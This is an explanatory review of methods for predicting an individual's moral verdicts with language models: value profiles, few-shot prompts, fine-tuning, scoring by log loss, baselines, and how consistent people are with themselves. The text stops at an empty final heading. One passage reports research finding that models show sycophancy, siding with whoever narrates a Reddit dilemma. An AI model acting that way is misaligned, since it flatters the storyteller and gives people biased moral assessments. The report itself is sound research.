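# Predicting a Person's Moral Judgments: Written Principles, Raw Examples and Trained Models

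## The prediction task and how it is scored

Predicting a person's moral judgments means estimating how she will judge a situation she has not yet judged, using her earlier judgments or other facts about her. Researchers now use language models for this. These are the programs behind chatbots, and they learn to continue a text by training on very large amounts of writing. Interest comes from developers who want assistants that fit the individual user, online platforms that want to know which readers will find a post hateful, and social scientists who want to simulate how a population would answer a question. Most experiments have asked people to rate offensive text, answer opinion surveys or choose between chatbot replies. Far fewer have asked for moral verdicts, so much of the evidence is only indirectly about moral judgment.

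Nora, an invented person, has read short descriptions of twelve everyday cases and given each a verdict of "acceptable" or "wrong". She accepted a man's praise for a friend's bad haircut, and a niece's assurance to a dying aunt that the family quarrel was over. She condemned an employee who called in sick to watch a football match while a colleague covered his shift. She excused a father who broke a promise because his child had a fever, but not a woman who dropped a dinner with a friend for a better invitation. She thought it acceptable for a passenger about to miss a flight to jump the queue, but wrong for a man to join his friends near the front of a line for concert tickets. The model must predict her verdicts on further cases. The researcher checks its predictions against held-out verdicts, which Nora has given but the model has never received.

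### What the model receives

One option is to summarize the twelve verdicts as a few principles in ordinary language, each accounting for several verdicts. A language model reads the verdicts and writes, for example, "Nora accepts lies that spare someone's feelings and condemns lies that win the liar an advantage." An executor, which may be another language model or a simple voting rule, then applies the principles to the new case without receiving the original verdicts. *Value Profiles for Encoding Human Variation* (Sorensen, Mishra and colleagues, 2025) describes a system of this kind and calls the written description a value profile. The design has a text bottleneck, meaning that the executor learns about Nora only through a short readable text. That text keeps the general pattern but omits details such as the dying aunt, verdicts that fit no pattern, and any of Nora's values that are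 hard to put into words. Sorensen and colleagues expect worse predictions for people whose values are hard to express.

In few-shot prompting, the researcher pastes Nora's cases and verdicts into the prompt, the text that the model receives, without summarizing them first. The researcher then adds the new case and asks the model to predict her answer. This keeps everything she said, including odd exceptions. But the pattern in her verdicts stays implicit, and neither Nora nor the researcher can easily tell which of the twelve verdicts influenced the prediction.

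Fine-tuning continues the training of an existing model on new data, here the verdicts of many people, and so changes its weights, the internal numbers that determine its output. The model then needs some sign of whose verdict to predict. Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Demographics*, put an identification number in front of each text. Deng, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *You Are What You Annotate*, instead gave each person a vector, a list of numbers that training adjusts along with the rest of the model. They also tried a vector that averages the labels the person has given elsewhere, which would carry a general leaning such as a readiness to answer "wrong" whatever the case. Training can pick up habits of Nora's that no one would think to write down, but it produces no description of her that she could read. It also needs data, and twelve verdicts are few by the standards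 of this work. The eight datasets that Deng and colleagues used averaged from 24 to 2,361 labelled examples per person.

A model can also work from a description of Nora and none of her verdicts, so she need not have judged anything. This method, persona conditioning, puts her age, her education, her answers to a questionnaire or the transcript of an interview into the prompt. These facts may correlate with her moral views but are not direct evidence of them, so the prediction relies on what the model has learned about people like her. In practice, researchers mix the methods. *Can LLM-Simulated Respondents Pre-Test Survey Questions?* (2026) reproduces a prompt for a survey of Baltimore residents that contains an instruction to answer as a resident of the city, followed by the respondent's profile, her answers from 2025 and the new questions. The paper's fine-tuned models received the same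 prompt, so they combined training with both the profile and the earlier answers.

### New cases and new people

A researcher can hold back verdicts for testing in two ways, and a good score means something different in each. In the first, the model might train on eight of Nora's verdicts, together with other people's, and be tested on her remaining four. The test then shows whether the model can apply what it learned about Nora to cases it has not seen, as an assistant that serves the same user for years would need to do. Orlikowski and colleagues call this an instance split, because they divide the texts between training and test while the same people may appear in both. Deng and colleagues use the term annotation split for a similar design.

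The alternative is to leave Nora out of training altogether. In what Orlikowski and colleagues call an annotator split, nobody in the test set appears in the training set, although the same texts may appear in both. This tests whether the model has learned anything about people in general that applies to someone new, such as how age or education is related to certain kinds of judgment.

A method can do well when tested on new texts from people in its training data and poorly when tested on new people. Orlikowski and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3 8B on people's ratings of how intimate, offensive, polite, safe or positive a text was, none of which are moral judgments. For people in the training data, adding a person's identification number greatly improved predictions on new texts over using the text alone. For new people it barely helped, as expected, since their numbers carry no information.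 More surprisingly, age, gender, race and education did no better for new people, though they had helped somewhat for people in the training data. Anyone claiming that a model "predicts individuals" should therefore specify whether the model was tested on people in its training data or on new people.

A system can still use a person's verdicts at prediction time even if it never trained on them. Sorensen and colleagues trained on half of their raters and tested on the other half, and also divided each test rater's own ratings. Some went into the prompt, either as raw examples or through a value profile, and the system had to predict the rest. This tests how well a system could use Nora's twelve verdicts if she joined after training had finished. An identification number would not help with a new person, because a model learns what the number stands for only by training on that person's verdicts.

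*The shape of individual differences in judgment* (2026) adds a stricter condition in which neither the raters nor the items appear in training. An unseen item has no average rating yet to serve as a baseline, so the researchers had to predict the average from the item's features before testing whether a model of the individual improved on it.

Leakage is another concern, especially in new-case tests. If Nora's prompt contains her verdict on a friend's haircut and the held-out case concerns a friend's hat, the model barely has to generalise. *From Demographics to Survey Anchors* (2026), a study of attitudes to retirement, removed one survey question at a time and predicted the answer from all the respondent's other answers. The paper cautions that leaving closely related questions in the prompt might raise the score, and that identifying them would require subjective expert judgment. Predicting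 later answers from earlier ones is a partial remedy. *When Can Digital Personas Reliably Approximate Human Survey Findings?* (2026) did this with survey answers from the same people, which is closer to real use, where the model makes its forecast before the verdict exists.

### Accuracy and log loss

Accuracy is the share of held-out verdicts on which the answer the model rates most likely matches the person's. It is easy to interpret but ignores how confident the model was. For example, one model might give a 55% probability that Nora will answer "wrong" to a held-out case in which a woman forgets her promise to water a neighbour's plants, while another gives 95%. If Nora answers "wrong", both predictions count equally as correct.

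Log loss separates them. For a single verdict it is

$$-\ln p,$$

where $p$ is the probability that the model assigned to the verdict the person actually gave, and the score for a whole test is the average over all the held-out verdicts. Lower is better. The 55% forecast costs 0.60 and the 95% forecast costs 0.05, while a forecast of 50%, which amounts to a coin toss, would have cost 0.69. Had Nora answered "acceptable", both models would have been wrong on accuracy, but the cautious one would have paid 0.80 and the confident one 3.00. The penalty climbs steeply towards certainty: *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) gives a loss of 4.6 for a 99% forecast that proves wrong.

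A more confident forecast lowers the average log loss only if it is right often enough. Suppose the cautious model repeats its 55% forecast and the confident model its 95% forecast on ten cases of this kind, and Nora answers "wrong" in seven of them. Both models have an accuracy of 70%, but the cautious model's average log loss is 0.66 and the confident model's is 0.93, which is worse than the coin toss. A third model that forecast 70% every time would have an average loss of 0.61, the lowest possible for a single forecast repeated across those ten cases. The 95% forecast has a lower average loss than the 55% one only when Nora answers "wrong" more than about four times in five.

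Statisticians call a score strictly proper if a forecaster can expect the best result only by reporting the probability she believes. Log loss is strictly proper, but accuracy is not. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025) gives the example of an event with a true probability of 60%, which Alice forecasts at 60% and Bob at 100%. Both predict that the event will happen, so both have an expected accuracy of 60%, even though Alice's forecast is perfect and Bob's is badly overconfident. Under log loss, Bob's penalty would be infinite if the event did not happen.

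Which score matters more depends on how the prediction is used. According to *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust* (2026), the error rate measures only the decision, while log loss is the relevant measure when someone acts on the stated confidence. That confidence matters a great deal if an assistant decides for Nora when it is sure and asks her when it is unsure.

Neither score alone shows how much the model learned from Nora. A model with no information about her already favours the answer most people would probably give (its majority prior), and on forgotten promises that may be enough to predict her judgments. Sorensen and colleagues therefore trained another copy of their model without any information about the rater. They measured how much a profile or a set of examples helped by how much it lowered the log loss compared with that copy.

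### Why accept a text bottleneck

Describing a person in a few sentences loses information, and in experiments by Sorensen and colleagues, raw examples generally predicted better than the profiles written from them. We can accept some loss because Nora can read the sentences, dispute them and change them. For example, the model might write that she condemns lies that win the liar an advantage. She might object that the football fan bothered her because a colleague had to cover his shift. Both explanations fit her verdicts on lies equally well, but they lead to different predictions about a new case, such as a man who praises his sister's play because he hopes to borrow her car. Sorensen and colleagues warn that several different values could explain the same ratings, and that the model writing the profile may pick one arbitrarily. Nora can correct that guess if it is written in plain words,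 but she would not know about it if it were encoded in a vector.

Correcting a profile is worthwhile only if the edit changes the prediction in the way a reader would expect. Sorensen and colleagues tested something close to this. They picked pairs of profiles that led to very different forecasts on the same question, then asked another model, Gemini, to match each profile to its forecast. It answered correctly between 80% and 96% of the time, depending on the dataset, where guessing would give 50%. That is encouraging, but the pairs were chosen to differ sharply and the judge was a language model. They only propose the editing itself, and they leave to future research how well people feel a profile represents them. They also worry about privacy, because some people may not want a machine to infer and write down their values, and they suggest that it may be better for people to create their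 own profiles, for instance through interviews.

Sorensen and colleagues relate this back-and-forth to reflective equilibrium, a method in moral philosophy that John Rawls set out in *A Theory of Justice* (1971). A person starts from her judgments about cases, looks for principles that account for them, and revises principles or judgments until the two agree. Knight (2017), in *Reflective Equilibrium*, gives the example of someone who considers the principle that lying is always wrong but judges that a particular lie would not be wrong. She can qualify the principle or give up the judgment. Sorensen and colleagues compare ratings to judgments, the profile to principles drawn from them, and the user's edits to reflection on whether she endorses those principles. They call the relation loose. One difference is that a user can edit her profile without reconsidering her ratings.

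A prediction score measures how well a method describes Nora's verdicts, not whether they are right. Mikhail (2011), in *Rawls' Concept of Reflective Equilibrium and Its Original Function*, separates the problem of describing people's moral judgments from the problem of which moral principles are justified. Rawls wanted to start from considered judgments, which people make when they are well informed, calm and have nothing to gain. Nora's twelve quick ratings may not meet those conditions, and even considered judgments can be grossly mistaken and confidently held, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium*. Brophy (2025), in *Wide Reflective Equilibrium in LLM Alignment*, reports an old objection that reflective equilibrium may do no more than organise the biases a person began with. Defenders reply that its wide form also tests judgments against independent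 theories, for example from psychology. A profile written from ratings alone has no such test, so if Nora is unfair to queue-jumpers, an accurate profile will reproduce that unfairness.

If a model is asked for its own opinion and disagrees with Nora, that does not count against her either. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026) gave models everyday dilemmas from Reddit and varied the presentation. Retelling a story from another point of view, or changing whether the verdict or the explanation came first, systematically shifted whom the models blamed, even though the changes added no moral evidence.

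## What a model predicts before it knows the person

A researcher gives a language model a case that Nora has not judged and no information about her. In the case, a man finds a wallet on a bus, keeps the cash and posts the rest back to the owner. The model predicts that Nora will judge this wrong. The prediction is very likely correct, because almost anyone would judge it wrong.

The model can do this because its training text includes a great deal of writing about how people behave, in advice columns, novels, newspapers and online quarrels. By learning to continue such writing, it also learns which judgments usually follow which kinds of story, and this gives it a majority prior. The prior predicts individuals well only because most people share most of their verdicts on everyday conduct. If opinion about the wallet split evenly, knowing common opinion would not help predict Nora's. So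 a method that predicts 84% of her verdicts may have learned a lot about her or almost nothing, depending on how many the prior would have predicted anyway.

### How closely models follow average opinion

In 2023 Danica Dillion and three co-authors reported, in *Can AI Language Models Replace Human Participants?*, that language models' judgments of moral scenarios closely tracked those of people in the United States. Memorization could explain this result, because the scenarios came from published research that may have been in the models' training text.

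Dillion, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Can Better Capture Human Judgments*, therefore added scenarios that were unlikely to be in the models' training data. They took 72 scenarios from the 2023 paper and rewrote each one to change its moral content, such as how much harm someone caused or whether they meant to. They recruited 727 people, representative of the US population in age, gender and ethnicity, to rate the scenarios from −4 (extremely immoral) to +4 (extremely moral). Four models rated them too. Across all 144 scenarios, the correlation between a model's ratings and the average human ratings ranged from 0.93 for GPT-3.5 to 0.97 for GPT-5, where 1 is a perfect linear relationship. On the rewritten scenarios alone, it ranged from 0.89 to 0.95, so memory of published scenarios can explain only a small part of the match.

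Correlation can make a model look more accurate than it is, though, because it ignores the distance between two ratings. GPT-5 had the highest correlation, but its ratings typically missed the human average by about one point on the nine-point scale. Qwen-3-32B, a smaller model, missed by about three quarters of a point. When Dillion and colleagues randomly split their human sample in half, the halves differed by only 0.23 points per scenario on average, so the models were still less accurate than a second sample of people would be.

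Models may nonetheless predict common opinion better than most people do. *AI Models Exceed Individual Human Accuracy in Predicting Everyday Social Norms* (2025) compared each model's average error with each person's on the same scenarios, and the models were more accurate than nearly all of the people. A person's sense of what others think comes from her own circle and leans towards her own views, whereas a model's training text comes from a great many people.

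"Common opinion" is also always the opinion of some particular population. Dillion and colleagues tested GPT-4.1 on 36 questions about family and gender roles from an international survey of 32 countries. The correlation between the model's answers and each country's average answers was 0.60, much lower than for the American moral scenarios. The model came closest to the averages for the United States and Italy and did worst on Greece and Japan. If Nora lives in Japan, the model's starting guess about her is likely to be worse, and it would have more to correct using her own data.

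### How closely models follow disagreement

A person's own data can help most where people disagree, and an average hides that disagreement. Russo, Nozza and colleagues (2026) studied moral disagreement in *The Pluralistic Moral Gap*, using posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask readers whether they were in the wrong. Their dataset contains 1,618 dilemmas and 51,776 verdicts from commenters, about 32 for each dilemma. They sorted the dilemmas into five bands by consensus, the share of commenters who took the majority side.

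The bands are almost equal in size, so we can't use the dataset to estimate how often people disagree in ordinary life. Someone who always predicted the majority verdict would match at least 90% of the individual verdicts in the band with the most agreement, and at most 60% in the band with the least. The accuracy of a predictor that knows nothing about the person therefore depends heavily on which cases the researcher chose, and equally good methods can have very different accuracies in studies that use different cases.

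Reddit posts are a common source of training text, so Russo and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini retell each post without the forum's typical framing. They kept only the 7.2% of dilemmas whose retellings the same model never flagged as resembling the forum. The retelling also removed a bias. On the original posts, models stayed close to the commenters when more than 90% of them supported the narrator, but strayed much further when more than 90% condemned the narrator. Russo and colleagues attribute this to sycophancy, the tendency to side with whoever is telling the story. On the retellings, the models were about equally close to the majority in both cases. A model's starting guess might therefore differ between a case Nora tells in her own words and a neutral description of the same events.

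Russo and colleagues then put each dilemma to ten models as many times as it had human verdicts, and compared the share of "acceptable" answers with the share among commenters. On average, the two shares differed by about 25 percentage points for the GPT models and by 22 for a panel that pooled the answers of all ten models. The match was good where nearly all commenters agreed. On the most contested dilemmas, the gap grew to about 34 points for the GPT models and 30 for the panel, and the models often gave one dominant verdict where people had split. The models' explanations also drew on a narrower range of values. The ten values they invoked most often made up 81.6% of all the values they mentioned, compared with 35.2% for the ten that people invoked most often.

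Dillion and colleagues think that the way researchers ask explains much of why models seem to know the majority view and little else. When researchers ask a model the same question many times, they treat each answer as if it came from a different person, but models tend to repeat themselves. So Dillion and colleagues also asked the models directly to estimate the population's average rating and standard deviation (how widely ratings scatter), or the proportion of people who would choose each point on the scale. They scored the results by total variation distance, which here is the share of responses that would have to move to another point on the scale for the predicted distribution to match the real one. GPT-5's distance was 0.54 with 500 repeated answers per scenario and 0.27 when it estimated the proportions directly.

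A distance of 0.27 still puts more than a quarter of the responses in the wrong place, and GPT-5's estimates of the standard deviation correlated only moderately (0.53) with the real ones. Even so, the result implies that part of the gap Russo and colleagues measured probably comes from their reliance on repeated answers, though nobody has asked direct questions about the same dilemmas to find out how much.

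Russo and colleagues narrowed the gap in another way. For each topic, they counted how often commenters' explanations invoked each of 60 values, such as loyalty, privacy or child welfare. They drew random sets of weights from these counts and told the model to judge each dilemma by one set at a time. The average gap fell from 22 points to 8. On 300 dilemmas they had not used to build the list of values, it fell from 24 to 11. The models could produce a realistic spread of verdicts once they had information about the community's values.

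None of this shows where Nora falls within the spread. Suppose a model correctly estimates that 40% of people would accept some action. Without evidence about her, its best forecast is a 60% chance that she will call the action wrong. That forecast has an expected log loss of 0.67, barely below the 0.69 of a 50% forecast. On a case where 95% of people agree, the expected log loss is only 0.20, so Nora's earlier verdicts can't improve the forecast much.

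Models can partly distinguish these two kinds of case. GPT-5 reported less confidence in its moral ratings on scenarios where people disagreed more, with a correlation of −0.44 between its confidence and the spread of human ratings. But its confidence was almost unrelated to its own error (−0.02). An assistant that consults Nora only when it reports low confidence would tend to ask about contested cases, which is useful, but it would not reliably catch its own mistakes.

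### What the person's data adds

Suppose a model is given Nora's twelve verdicts and tested on 100 held-out cases, each with the answer "acceptable" or "wrong". Nora sides with the majority on 80 of them. A predictor that always gives the majority verdict scores 80 without using any information about her, but it misses all 20 of her dissenting verdicts. If the model is right on 78 of the 80 cases where she agrees with the majority and 6 of the 20 where she dissents, it scores 84. Her data adds 4 points because the model gets six more of her dissenting verdicts right but two fewer of the others.

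The method's 84% accuracy on Nora's verdicts is a modest improvement on the 80% from always predicting the majority verdict, and it still misses most of her dissenting verdicts. It went against the majority on only eight cases and was right on six. If each of those eight predictions had been a coin toss, six or more would have been right about one time in seven. One person and 100 cases are too few to conclude much from, so researchers pool the results of many people.

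Log loss gives a finer measure of what a person's data is worth. Let $p_0(v_i)$ be the probability that a model without Nora's data gave to her actual verdict on held-out case $i$, and $p_1(v_i)$ the probability from a model that has her data. Over $N$ held-out verdicts, the predictive information in her data is

$$I = \left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ln p_0(v_i)\right) - \left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ln p_1(v_i)\right),$$

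which is the log loss without her data minus the log loss with it. Suppose Nora dissents on a case and both models name the majority verdict. If the model without her data gave her real answer a probability of 20% and the model with her data gave it 40%, neither scores a point for accuracy, but the log loss on that case drops from 1.61 to 0.92. Predictive information can also be negative. A model that reads too much into a few odd verdicts may become less certain of, or even abandon, a majority verdict that Nora in fact shares.

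Sorensen and colleagues adapt this measure from a general theory of "usable" information, in which the amount of information depends on the kind of model making the predictions. A stronger model might extract more from the same twelve verdicts, so the number is not a fixed property of Nora's data.

### Why both models need the same training

The formula gives a fair answer only if the two models differ solely in their access to the person's data. Fine-tuning also teaches a model things unrelated to Nora, such as the format of the answers, how often people in general say "wrong", and how cautious to be.

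Suppose 55% of people take the majority side on a set of contested cases. An untrained model that always puts 95% on the majority verdict has an average log loss of 1.38. After training on many people's verdicts, the same model might learn to put 55% on it, and its loss would fall to 0.69. If a researcher compared the untrained model without Nora's data to the trained model with it, the data would appear to reduce the loss by 0.69 even if the trained model made no use of it.

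Sorensen and colleagues avoid this by fine-tuning two copies of a model on the same ratings from the same people, one with information about the rater and one without. The copy without that information is the no-person baseline.

*Not Your Diary, Just Your Topic* (Romanova, Kiselev and colleagues, 2026) measured how much difference the choice of baseline makes. The model had to sort news articles into 15 categories, which is not a moral task, using six earlier articles from the same user's history as a guide. The table below gives the main results, averaged over three training runs except in the last row.

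| What the model received at the test | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| The user's own history | 79.4% |
| No history, after training without any | 77.1% |
| No history, after training with it | 74.5% |
| A synthetic history resembling the user's own | 78.2% |
| A similar user's history | 75.8% |
| A random user's history | 69.2% |
| Nothing: always the most common category | 47.6% |

A model trained with people's histories scored 4.8 points higher with them than when they were hidden at test time, but only 2.3 points higher than a model trained without them. The difference of about 2.6 points measures how much a model's score drops because it has lost information it learned to rely on. When Romanova and colleagues instead gave histories to a model trained without them, it ran category names together and gave no valid answers.

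Researchers who write prompts but don't train models have a simpler task, because they can send the same prompt with and without Nora's data. But a badly worded baseline makes the personal data look more valuable than it is. A prompt that asks for the model's own opinion may not get its best estimate of what a typical person would say, and the results of Dillion and colleagues show how much better that estimate can be when the prompt asks for it directly.

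### Checking that the gain comes from the person

The no-person baseline measures how well a model predicts verdicts without information about the individual. Another check predicts that Nora will agree with the majority of the other people who judged the same case. The researcher must leave Nora out of the count, since with three or four raters her own verdict could decide the majority. This check can be harder to beat because it uses actual verdicts, while the no-person baseline uses a model's estimate of them. *The shape of individual differences in judgment*, described in the previous section, uses a related measure, the average rating of an item.

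The check requires several people to judge the same case, which many datasets do not provide. Among the six that Sorensen and colleagues used, the opinion survey has 731,000 answers to just 77 questions, so a majority is easy to find. The hate-speech dataset has about two ratings per text, and the chat dataset has one per conversation, so a trained model has to predict what most people would say. Real use also requires such a model, because an assistant advising Nora on a quarrel with her sister cannot look up how 30 other people judged it.

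A cruder baseline ignores the case and always gives the most common answer overall. In the news task this scored 47.6%, while giving each user the category they had used most often in the training data scored 67.5%. These simple scores are worth reporting because a model may learn only a habit, such as Nora's general readiness to say "wrong". Both are well below the 77.1% scored by a trained model that reads the article but knows nothing about the user, so comparing a personalized model only with the most common answer would greatly overstate what personal data contributes.

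Researchers can also keep the model and give it someone else's data. If another person's verdicts help as much as Nora's, the model is not using what is particular to her. *APeB* (2026) applies this check to 500 shopping sessions. The study gave three models either no history, a different user's history of the same length, or the real user's history, and counted how often each model picked the product the user had bought over a tempting alternative. The other user's history did about as well as no history, and the real one did substantially better, so the improvement did not come merely from adding text to the prompt.

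If a model does worse when given a stranger's history, that does not show it learned anyone's tastes, because a stranger's history also concerns different products. Romanova and colleagues found that replacing a user's own history with a random user's lowered their model's score by 10.1 points, while using the history of someone with similar articles lowered it by only 3.6. They then built synthetic histories from many other users' articles, matching the original in text and category. The user's own history now had an advantage of only 0.9 points, which might be chance, so most of the model's apparent knowledge of the user was knowledge of their usual topics.

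The advantage was smaller still for people who were not in the training data. In a separate experiment that held out half the users, predictions based on a user's own history beat those based on a similar user's by 3.2 points for users in the training data. For the held-out users, the difference was 0.65 points, with a margin of error that included zero. The models may have partly learned to recognise familiar users, though Romanova and colleagues point out that each of these models was also trained on fewer people.

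Their findings weaken an argument in *PRIME* (2025), which describes a system that keeps a written summary of each user and a set of weights fine-tuned on that user's data. When the researchers swapped in the summaries and weights of other users, from the most similar to the least similar, every score dropped. They concluded that the system captures more than the popular choice. The drop shows that the system uses its information about the user, but it does not show how much of that information concerns preferences, because even the most similar user posts about somewhat different things.

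Moral verdicts allow a cleaner version of the test. If Nora and another person have judged the same twelve cases, a researcher can swap only their verdicts, so the topics stay the same. Any loss of accuracy must then come from the difference between the two people's judgments.

Finally, researchers can score dissenting verdicts separately. Three different methods could each score 84 on Nora's 100 cases. The method described above gets 6 of her 20 dissents right and 2 of her ordinary verdicts wrong. Another might get 4 dissents right and no ordinary verdicts wrong, which would make it a cautious assistant that rarely misrepresents her. A third might get all 20 dissents right and 16 ordinary verdicts wrong. A report needs the accuracy on both groups, because the overall score doesn't show these differences. Accuracy on dissents alone isn't enough either, because a predictor that always contradicted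 the majority would get all 20 right and the other 80 wrong.

A good forecast can also have low accuracy on dissents. If Nora has a 30% chance of dissenting on each of ten cases, the best single guess for each is the majority verdict, which misses all of her dissents. Some of those dissents may be slips that she would not repeat a week later. Log loss is fairer here because a model scores better for raising the probability of a dissent from 10% to 30%, even if it still predicts the majority verdict.

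Published studies seldom score an individual's dissents in exactly this way, but several come close. Russo and colleagues break down their results by consensus, which shows where models diverge from the crowd but not whether they can predict a particular commenter. *PRIME* instead discards easy items. It tests each question on two small language models without the user's history, and keeps only questions for which those models rank the right answer first at most 30% of the time and in their top three at most half the time. This concentrates the test on questions that need personal data. It also makes the no-person baseline look weaker than in ordinary use, because the remaining questions are ones on which such models did poorly. Other tests go further and reverse a person's preferences, so that following the majority gives the wrong answer.

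### Low error with little knowledge of the person

*Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (Di Cursi, Boldrini and colleagues, 2026) shows what a study can miss without these controls. The researchers predicted personality scores rather than moral verdicts, but they could compare their predictions with real people's answers. Their data came from 125 Facebook users who had taken a personality test and shared their posts. A model read one user's posts and filled in a 60-item questionnaire as that user. The researchers then turned its answers into scores from 1 to 5 on five traits, including openness, which is roughly a person's curiosity and taste for new ideas. They tested GPT-4 and three small models with public weights.

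For comparison, they had the same models fill in the questionnaire without any posts. They also tried three predictors that used no language model. One always gave the middle of the scale, and another always gave the population average from an earlier study of more than 130,000 people. The third, their main reference, drew a score at random from that population's distribution.

On openness, GPT-4 with the user's posts was off by 0.50 points on average, compared with 0.68 for the random draws. Random draws are a weak baseline, though. If scores follow a bell curve, drawing at random from that curve gives an average error about 40% higher than always guessing the average. The models that received no posts were a stronger baseline. GPT-4 without posts was off by 0.58, so the posts helped it a little. Two of the small models, Gemma and Llama, were off by only 0.47 without posts, which was better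 than GPT-4 with them.

Di Cursi and colleagues then divided the users by their real scores. GPT-4's average error was about 0.2 points for the quarter with the highest openness, about 0.4 for the middle half, and about 1.1 for the quarter with the lowest openness, which was worse than the random draws. Careful forecasts also have larger errors for unusual people, because guesses made under uncertainty stay near the average. But that would produce large errors at both ends, and here they were nearly all at the low end. The typical user in this sample scored 4.25 out of 5, so a model that predicted fairly high openness for almost everyone would produce this pattern. Its average error would be low, but it would be badly wrong about the least open users, for whom an individual prediction matters most.

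Some of the largest apparent gains from the posts came from weak starting points. When Llama answered the whole questionnaire at once, its error on agreeableness fell from 1.33 without posts to 0.68 with them. Random draws from the population, which use no information about the individual, had an error of 0.75, so most of Llama's improvement only brought it to that level. Mistral, another small model, reached 0.54 without posts when it answered one question at a time. Gains should be measured against the strongest available baseline, whichever model or method it comes from.

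GPT-4's predictions of agreeableness did improve with the posts for more than one group of users, including those with low scores, but longer texts did not steadily reduce the error. In a separate experiment, the researchers gave each model the user's real trait scores, so that it had nothing to infer, and asked it to answer the questionnaire accordingly. GPT-4 reproduced high and low scores convincingly for extraversion and neuroticism, and less consistently for the other three traits. The small models still tended to give answers too close to the average at one end of the scale or the other. Di Cursi and colleagues note that newer models may do better.

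## How consistent people are with themselves

Even a perfect model of Nora would get some of her held-out verdicts wrong, because she would not repeat all of them herself. Researchers can estimate how many by giving the same people the same cases again some days later, which psychologists call a test-retest design. The most detailed work of this kind on moral judgment uses a single kind of case, in which participants choose which of two invented patients gets the only available kidney.

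### The same cases, asked again

Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, recruited people online for up to ten sessions over two weeks. Each session presented 60 pairs of patients, who differed in features such as the years of life they would gain and how long they had waited. The same six pairs appeared in every session, with the order of the patients and their features shuffled to make the pairs harder to recognise. After the researchers excluded people who answered fewer than half the questions, 19 participants remained in the first study and 52 in the second, which used more complicated patients and showed the six pairs twice per session.

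Stability here is the share of a person's answers to a pair that matched her most common answer. The table gives the results of the second study, along with the share of all answers that went to the more popular patient. A predictor that always named the majority's choice would score roughly that share.

| Repeated pair | Answers matching the majority's choice | Answers matching the person's own usual choice |
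|---|---|---|
| Three uncontested pairs | 99.2% to 99.7% | 99.0% to 99.6% |
| Contested pair 1 | 63.2% | 85.8% |
| Contested pair 2 | 52.9% | 86.4% |
| Contested pair 3 | 71.9% | 87.9% |

Personal data can add nothing on the uncontested pairs. On contested pair 2, predicting the majority's choice is little better than chance, while predicting the person's own usual choice is right 86% of the time. So people differ from one another in lasting ways that a model could in principle learn. But people are least consistent on the pairs where a model could learn most. Only five of the 52 participants never changed their answer on any of the six pairs.

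The measure slightly overstates how consistent erratic people are, because it identifies their usual answer after the fact. Someone who tossed a coin to answer all 20 showings of a pair would still match her own most common answer about 59% of the time on average.

*Moral Change or Noise?* (Keswani, Cousins and colleagues, 2025), a larger study by an overlapping team, found much the same. It analysed 404 people who completed three to five sessions, up to three days apart. On average, between 6% and 20% of answers departed from the person's usual one, depending on the pair of patients. Answers were most stable when seven of the eight features favoured the same patient. Boerstler and colleagues also cite Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2023), who found that 8% to 20% of participants reversed their judgment on dilemmas about sacrificing some people to save others. None of these studies covers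 everyday cases like Nora's.

Another analysis by Boerstler and colleagues found people much less consistent, partly because of its method. They fitted a separate statistical model to each session and compared the models' choices over every possible pair of patients. In the second study, models of the same person from different sessions agreed on 80% of pairs, only slightly more than the 73% for models of two different people. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because each session's model was fitted to at most 60 answers, while the models of different people were fitted to answers from all of their sessions. When the researchers ran the procedure on artificial answers that followed one fixed rule, the session models agreed only 89% of the time, so about half of the apparent inconsistency comes from fitting models to so few answers.

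### Carelessness, indecision and changes of mind

Nora might change a verdict because she wasn't paying attention, never had a settled view, or has changed her mind. An assistant should ignore careless answers, treat unsettled ones with caution, and follow her new view if she has changed her mind.

Carelessness explains little of the instability in the kidney studies. In their second study, Boerstler and colleagues asked participants to confirm every choice, and participants changed fewer than 2% of them. Leaving out quick answers did not raise stability. On the contested pairs, people took longer when they departed from their usual choice, whereas we would expect careless answers to be quicker. On contested pair 2, for example, these answers took 13.7 seconds on average, against 9.1 for the usual choice. However, both teams had already discarded data from people who failed attention checks,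 so users of a real product might well be less consistent.

Indecision fits the evidence better. Boerstler and colleagues estimated how much weight each person gave to each feature. People's answers on the contested pairs were least stable when the two patients' total scores under those weights were close (a rank correlation of 0.54 between stability and the gap in scores). *Indecision Modeling* (McElfresh, Chan and colleagues, 2020) studied indecision directly by putting 15 kidney questions to two groups. The 62 people in one group could answer that they would flip a coin, and did so for 275 of their 930 answers (30%). The 60 people in the other group had to pick a patient.

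If people who preferred to flip a coin had chosen at random when forced to pick, the less popular patient would have received about 23% of the forced answers, but the actual share was 17%. Assuming the two groups were otherwise alike, undecided people picked the more popular patient roughly seven times in ten when forced. A forced verdict from an undecided person therefore gives some information about her, but less than it appears to.

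People who are unsure can also give the same answer every time. McElfresh and colleagues describe two patients who need a kidney and are identical except that one has three drinks a week and the other four. Participants who had to choose overwhelmingly gave the kidney to the lighter drinker, but most flipped a coin when they could. If Nora condemned something only because the form offered two boxes, she might tick the same box every time, and a retest would not reveal her doubt.

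People also decline to choose for different reasons. In a second study, McElfresh and colleagues fitted several rules to each participant's answers and found that no single rule fitted everyone best. One rule was that a person declines when the patients seem about equally deserving, and another was that a person declines when both have strong claims.

Language models show little of this hesitation. In *Who Gets the Kidney?*, Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues (2026) put 14 kidney cases to models including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which are no longer the newest. About 17% of human answers went against the majority, compared with 0.2% to 6% of each model's answers. The models rarely chose a coin flip when they could. A model may therefore be confident about the cases on which Nora is torn, though training on human answers partly corrected this in the study.

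A change of mind is the hardest kind of inconsistency to identify. Keswani and colleagues estimated how many patient features each person was using and found that about half of the participants relied on fewer as the sessions went on. These people may have worked out what mattered to them, which would make their later answers the better guide, or they may have been tired, which would make their earlier answers better. Keswani and colleagues conclude that choices alone can't show which explanation is right and that researchers need to ask people for their reasons.

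Asking someone about the same case in several sessions gives a clue to whether she has changed her mind. She probably has if she judges it acceptable three times and then wrong three times, but probably not if her answers alternate. Two sessions are too few to distinguish these patterns.

### The best possible accuracy

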